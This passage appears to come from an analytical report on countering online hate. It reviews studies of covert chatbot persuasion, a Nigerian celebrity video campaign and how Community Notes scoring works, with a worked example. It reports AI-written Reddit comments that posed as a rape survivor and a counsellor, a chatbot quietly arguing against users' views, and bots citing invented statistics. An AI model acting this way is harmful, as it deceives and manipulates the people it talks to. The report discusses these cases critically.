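Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show how much persuasion depends on actually having the conversation. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers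 estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the conversation would shift about 21% of votes and the quiet arguments about 1%.

One reason is that 40% of the people in the first group never heard the arguments, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to steer them towards economics. Most people rarely bring up a given policy, and a chatbot that keeps raising it will make them suspicious.

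Hostile commenters are likely to be even harder to engage. If a site invited everyone who posted a hostile comment to talk to a bot, one in 20 accepted, and each conversation had the 21-point effect, the average effect across everyone invited would be about one point. Most people also had less settled views on basic income than they would on gay people or immigrants. Those who accepted might be the ones already having doubts.

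The invitation could still be worth testing, because it costs little and the conversation would be private. The newspaper might add it to the message that explains a removal: "If you'd like to talk about why, our chatbot is here." It shouldn't expect a permanent change, because when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

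The site would also have to check the bot's facts. Participants were bad at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones. A bot that defended gay residents with invented statistics might persuade some people, but it would mislead them and embarrass the residents when somebody looked up the numbers.

### Whether to disclose that a machine wrote the reply

In 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit community whose members invite others to change their minds, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there. Some were written as if by people with relevant experience, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The community's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and nobody there had agreed to take part in an experiment. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

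The members of r/changemyview had at least asked for counterarguments, but they had not agreed to hear invented life stories. A story about surviving rape persuades people largely because they believe it happened. The same would be true of a reply such as "My brother is gay, and comments like this stay with him for days". A machine has no brother, so it should describe a target's experience only when quoting a real person who has agreed to be quoted.

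Secret bots also mislead bystanders about other people's opinions. If five apparent neighbours object to the first library comment, a gay resident may reasonably feel safer in the town, but he has learned nothing about his neighbours if the newspaper's software wrote all five objections. Once readers find out, they may suspect that a bot had written the chess club reply too.

If Bär and colleagues are right that people resent empathy from a machine, labelling replies as machine-written would make that resentment more common. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Both could be true, since people may accept information from a machine but not sympathy. An experiment could test this by sending the same machine-written replies with and without a label.

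A person can also use AI to draft a reply, then edit and post it. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024), people hesitate to use replies written entirely by AI because the replies seem inauthentic and don't sound like them. Some think writing help would make answering hate less upsetting and help them express what they mean. Such help would suit residents who want to reply but don't know what to say. Drafting with AI saves less time than full automation, but a person reads the comment before replying and takes responsibility for the reply.

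### A celebrity campaign in Nigeria

A message campaign can reach people before they post, without replying to anyone in particular. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, tested such a campaign on X in Nigeria, where ethnic tensions are long-standing. They identified 73,136 users who had posted, shared or liked hateful posts about Nigerian ethnic groups at least twice. They sorted these users into clusters of people who often mentioned one another, then randomly assigned about half the users to the campaign, mostly by whole clusters.

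For 20 weeks from November 2023, the researchers paid X to show these users a 42-second video. In it, seven Nigerian actors, musicians and comedians from several ethnic groups asked people to stop posting hate about other groups. They said that posting it leads to violence and "makes us all less safe", but did not accuse viewers of anything.

X showed the video to only 45.8% of the users assigned to the campaign. Across everyone assigned, including those who never saw it, hateful posts and reposts fell by 2.5%. If the whole effect came from the people who saw it, their hateful posts fell by 2.5 / 0.458, or about 5.5%.

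These are small changes for any one person. Participants averaged about four hateful posts a month, so a 2.5% fall is roughly one fewer post per person every ten months. For the newspaper, the same fall would prevent one rule-breaking comment every two weeks. The method makes more sense for a national platform, where a small percentage adds up to thousands of posts. The campaign was cheap, at about $7,500 a month.

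The researchers estimate that reducing hate through moderation costs over three times as much. That comparison is very rough, because they guessed X's spending on moderation in Nigeria from its worldwide number of moderators and an assumed wage of $10 an hour, and took the share of hate that moderators remove from an old figure for Facebook. Moderators also deal with scams, nudity and much else.

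### Side effects and persistence

The campaign also reduced the total number of posts by 4.6%, which is more than the fall in hateful posts, though the difference could be due to chance. Hangartner and colleagues saw a similar pattern after empathetic replies. The Nigerian users may have been persuaded by the message, or they may just have enjoyed X less because they kept seeing the same advertisement. Those who saw the video at all saw it about 50 times on average.

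The campaign reduced hateful posts by 3.2% among the half of users whose earlier posts had been less hateful, but had no clear effect on the other half. Sonntag found much the same with replies in Germany.

Jahani and colleagues report that about 75% of the reduction in hateful posting lasted through the four months after the campaign. They measured how much each user's hateful posting changed during the campaign, whether or not the user was assigned to it, and estimated how much of that change remained later. They did not compare the two groups after the videos stopped. The estimate therefore includes changes the campaign didn't cause. If someone started a new job in January and stopped using X, that would count as a lasting change even if he never saw the video. The 75% is a good estimate for the campaign only if its effect faded at the same rate as changes with other causes.

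The researchers also studied 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts the participants had often shared. By chance, the campaign included a larger share of some accounts' audiences than others. For each extra percentage point of an account's audience assigned to the campaign, participants shared its hateful posts 2.9% less. People outside the experiment also seemed to share them less, by 2.1%, but that result is less certain.

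From this, the researchers calculate that the campaign cut hateful reposts of these accounts by an average of about 53%. At 2.9% per percentage point of the audience in the campaign, a cut that large takes about 18 points. The calculation assumes that every point has the same effect, starting from an audience with nobody in the campaign. Few of the 400 accounts can have had such an audience, because participants made up a large part of the accounts' audiences and half of the participants were in the campaign. The finding that the campaign reduced hateful reposts is well supported, but the 53% figure is an extrapolation.

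People who never saw the video may have shared less because X showed them fewer of these posts. X's software may rank a post lower when it gets less attention. The researchers found no sign of the main alternative, that participants had broken the chains through which posts spread. If the ranking explanation is right, the campaign led an algorithm to reduce some accounts' reach without removing anything. That is much milder than a ban, since the accounts lost readers when other users lost interest. But whoever pays for such a campaign gains some of the influence over debate that critics fear from organized replies.

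A campaign also does not support someone who has just read an insult. A video that the commenter may have watched last month does not help a gay resident who reads "Keep them out of the library".

### How Community Notes work

Crowd-written notes appear beside the post they concern, so everyone who sees the post can read them. Twitter began testing them in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and they are now called Community Notes. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public sees only the notes that score well enough.

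An early version showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. A group of friends could easily get round that rule by rating one another's notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating with a formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is how favourably people rate notes in general, *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is, and *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The note's score is *i*ₙ, the part of its appeal that neither generosity nor viewpoint can explain.

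The software infers people's viewpoints from their ratings. It tries different values until its predictions come close to the actual ratings, and people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar values of *f*ᵤ. It also penalizes large values, more heavily for *i*ₙ than for the viewpoint terms, so a note gets a high score only when shared viewpoints can't explain its ratings.

### A worked example

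Suppose someone comments on the newspaper's page, "The library is cancelling story time to make room for queers." Readers propose three notes:

- Note A: "Story time is still every Saturday at ten."
- Note B: "Only a bigot would believe this."
- Note C: "The library's calendar shows no cancelled children's events."

Suppose raters from one side of local politics have a viewpoint of +1 and raters from the other side have −1. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, as in *Community Notes by X*, an explanation of the system. Let *μ* be 0.5 and assume all raters are equally generous, so *i*ᵤ is 0.

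Both sides rate Note A helpful, so the formula has to give 1 for each side. This means *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0.5. The only solution is *i*ₙ = 0.5 and *f*ₙ = 0, so Note A scores 0.5.

One side rates Note B helpful and the other rates it unhelpful, so *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = −0.5. Solving these gives *i*ₙ = 0 and *f*ₙ = 0.5. Viewpoint explains all of the ratings, and Note B scores 0.

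So far, only raters on the +1 side have rated Note C, and all of them found it helpful. The only condition is *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.5, which many pairs of values satisfy, so the penalty determines which pair is used. If the penalty is 5 × *i*ₙ² + *f*ₙ², the pair with the smallest penalty is *i*ₙ = 0.08 and *f*ₙ = 0.42.

| | Helpful ratings, +1 side | Helpful ratings, −1 side | Share helpful | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
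| Note A | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Note B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Note C | 20 of 20 | none yet | 100% | 0.08 |

If the newspaper shows notes that score at least 0.4, only Note A appears. The old 84% rule would also have shown Note C. Note C is accurate, and its score will rise to 0.5 if ten people from the other side also rate it helpful. In this simplified example, another 20 helpful ratings from the same side would not raise it.

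This protects notes against groups that can defeat a simple count of flags. A determined group could still cheat by having some members rate like the other side for a few months and then switch, but that takes much more patience than asking members in a group chat to flag a comment.

### Coverage, speed and effects

In the first 45 weeks of the pilot, 2,558 people wrote 15,368 notes on 10,321 tweets, or about 33 tweets a day. By October 2024, users had written over 1.28 million notes on about 738,000 posts. These totals include notes that never scored well enough to appear, so far fewer posts displayed a note.

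The formula also makes notes slow to appear. Somebody has to write a note, and then enough people from both sides have to rate it. By then, many readers will have seen the comment and left.

Notes seem to help the people who see them. In survey experiments with Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues showed some people a misleading tweet with a note and others the same tweet without one. Those who saw the note were less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, and the effect was about as large as that of professional fact-checks. On Twitter itself, people who saw a note on a tweet were less likely to like or share it. The researchers worked for Twitter, but the company published the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can check how the algorithm selects notes.

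Meta now has Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and like X, it looks for agreement between contributors with different views. Since 2025, X has let AI programs write notes, while people still rate them. This could shorten the wait for a first draft, but it doesn't add raters. In the pilot, notes received an average of about ten ratings. If AI doubled the number of notes and people rated no more than before, the average would fall to about five, and many good notes would take longer to appear.

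### Using notes against insults

Both companies built their notes for misleading posts, so using them against hostile comments is an extrapolation. Notes should work best on hostile rumours, such as the story time comment, which contains a claim that anyone can check. People who dislike the library evening may still want to know when to bring their children.

"Queers are disgusting" makes no such claim. A note calling the comment cruel would appear only if people on both sides rated it helpful. In a town where nearly everyone accepts gay people, it might appear quickly, but the commenter would probably get plenty of replies there anyway. In a town divided over gay people, the ratings would look like those for Note B, and no note would appear. The formula would be working as intended, but gay residents would get less support in the divided town, where they need it more.

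The newspaper could improve a note's chances of being rated helpful by asking for notes that add a fact instead of a judgement, such as the one about the chess club. Some people who dislike gay people might rate that note as helpful, but others would call it irrelevant. The newspaper should still remove threats without waiting for volunteers to rate a note.
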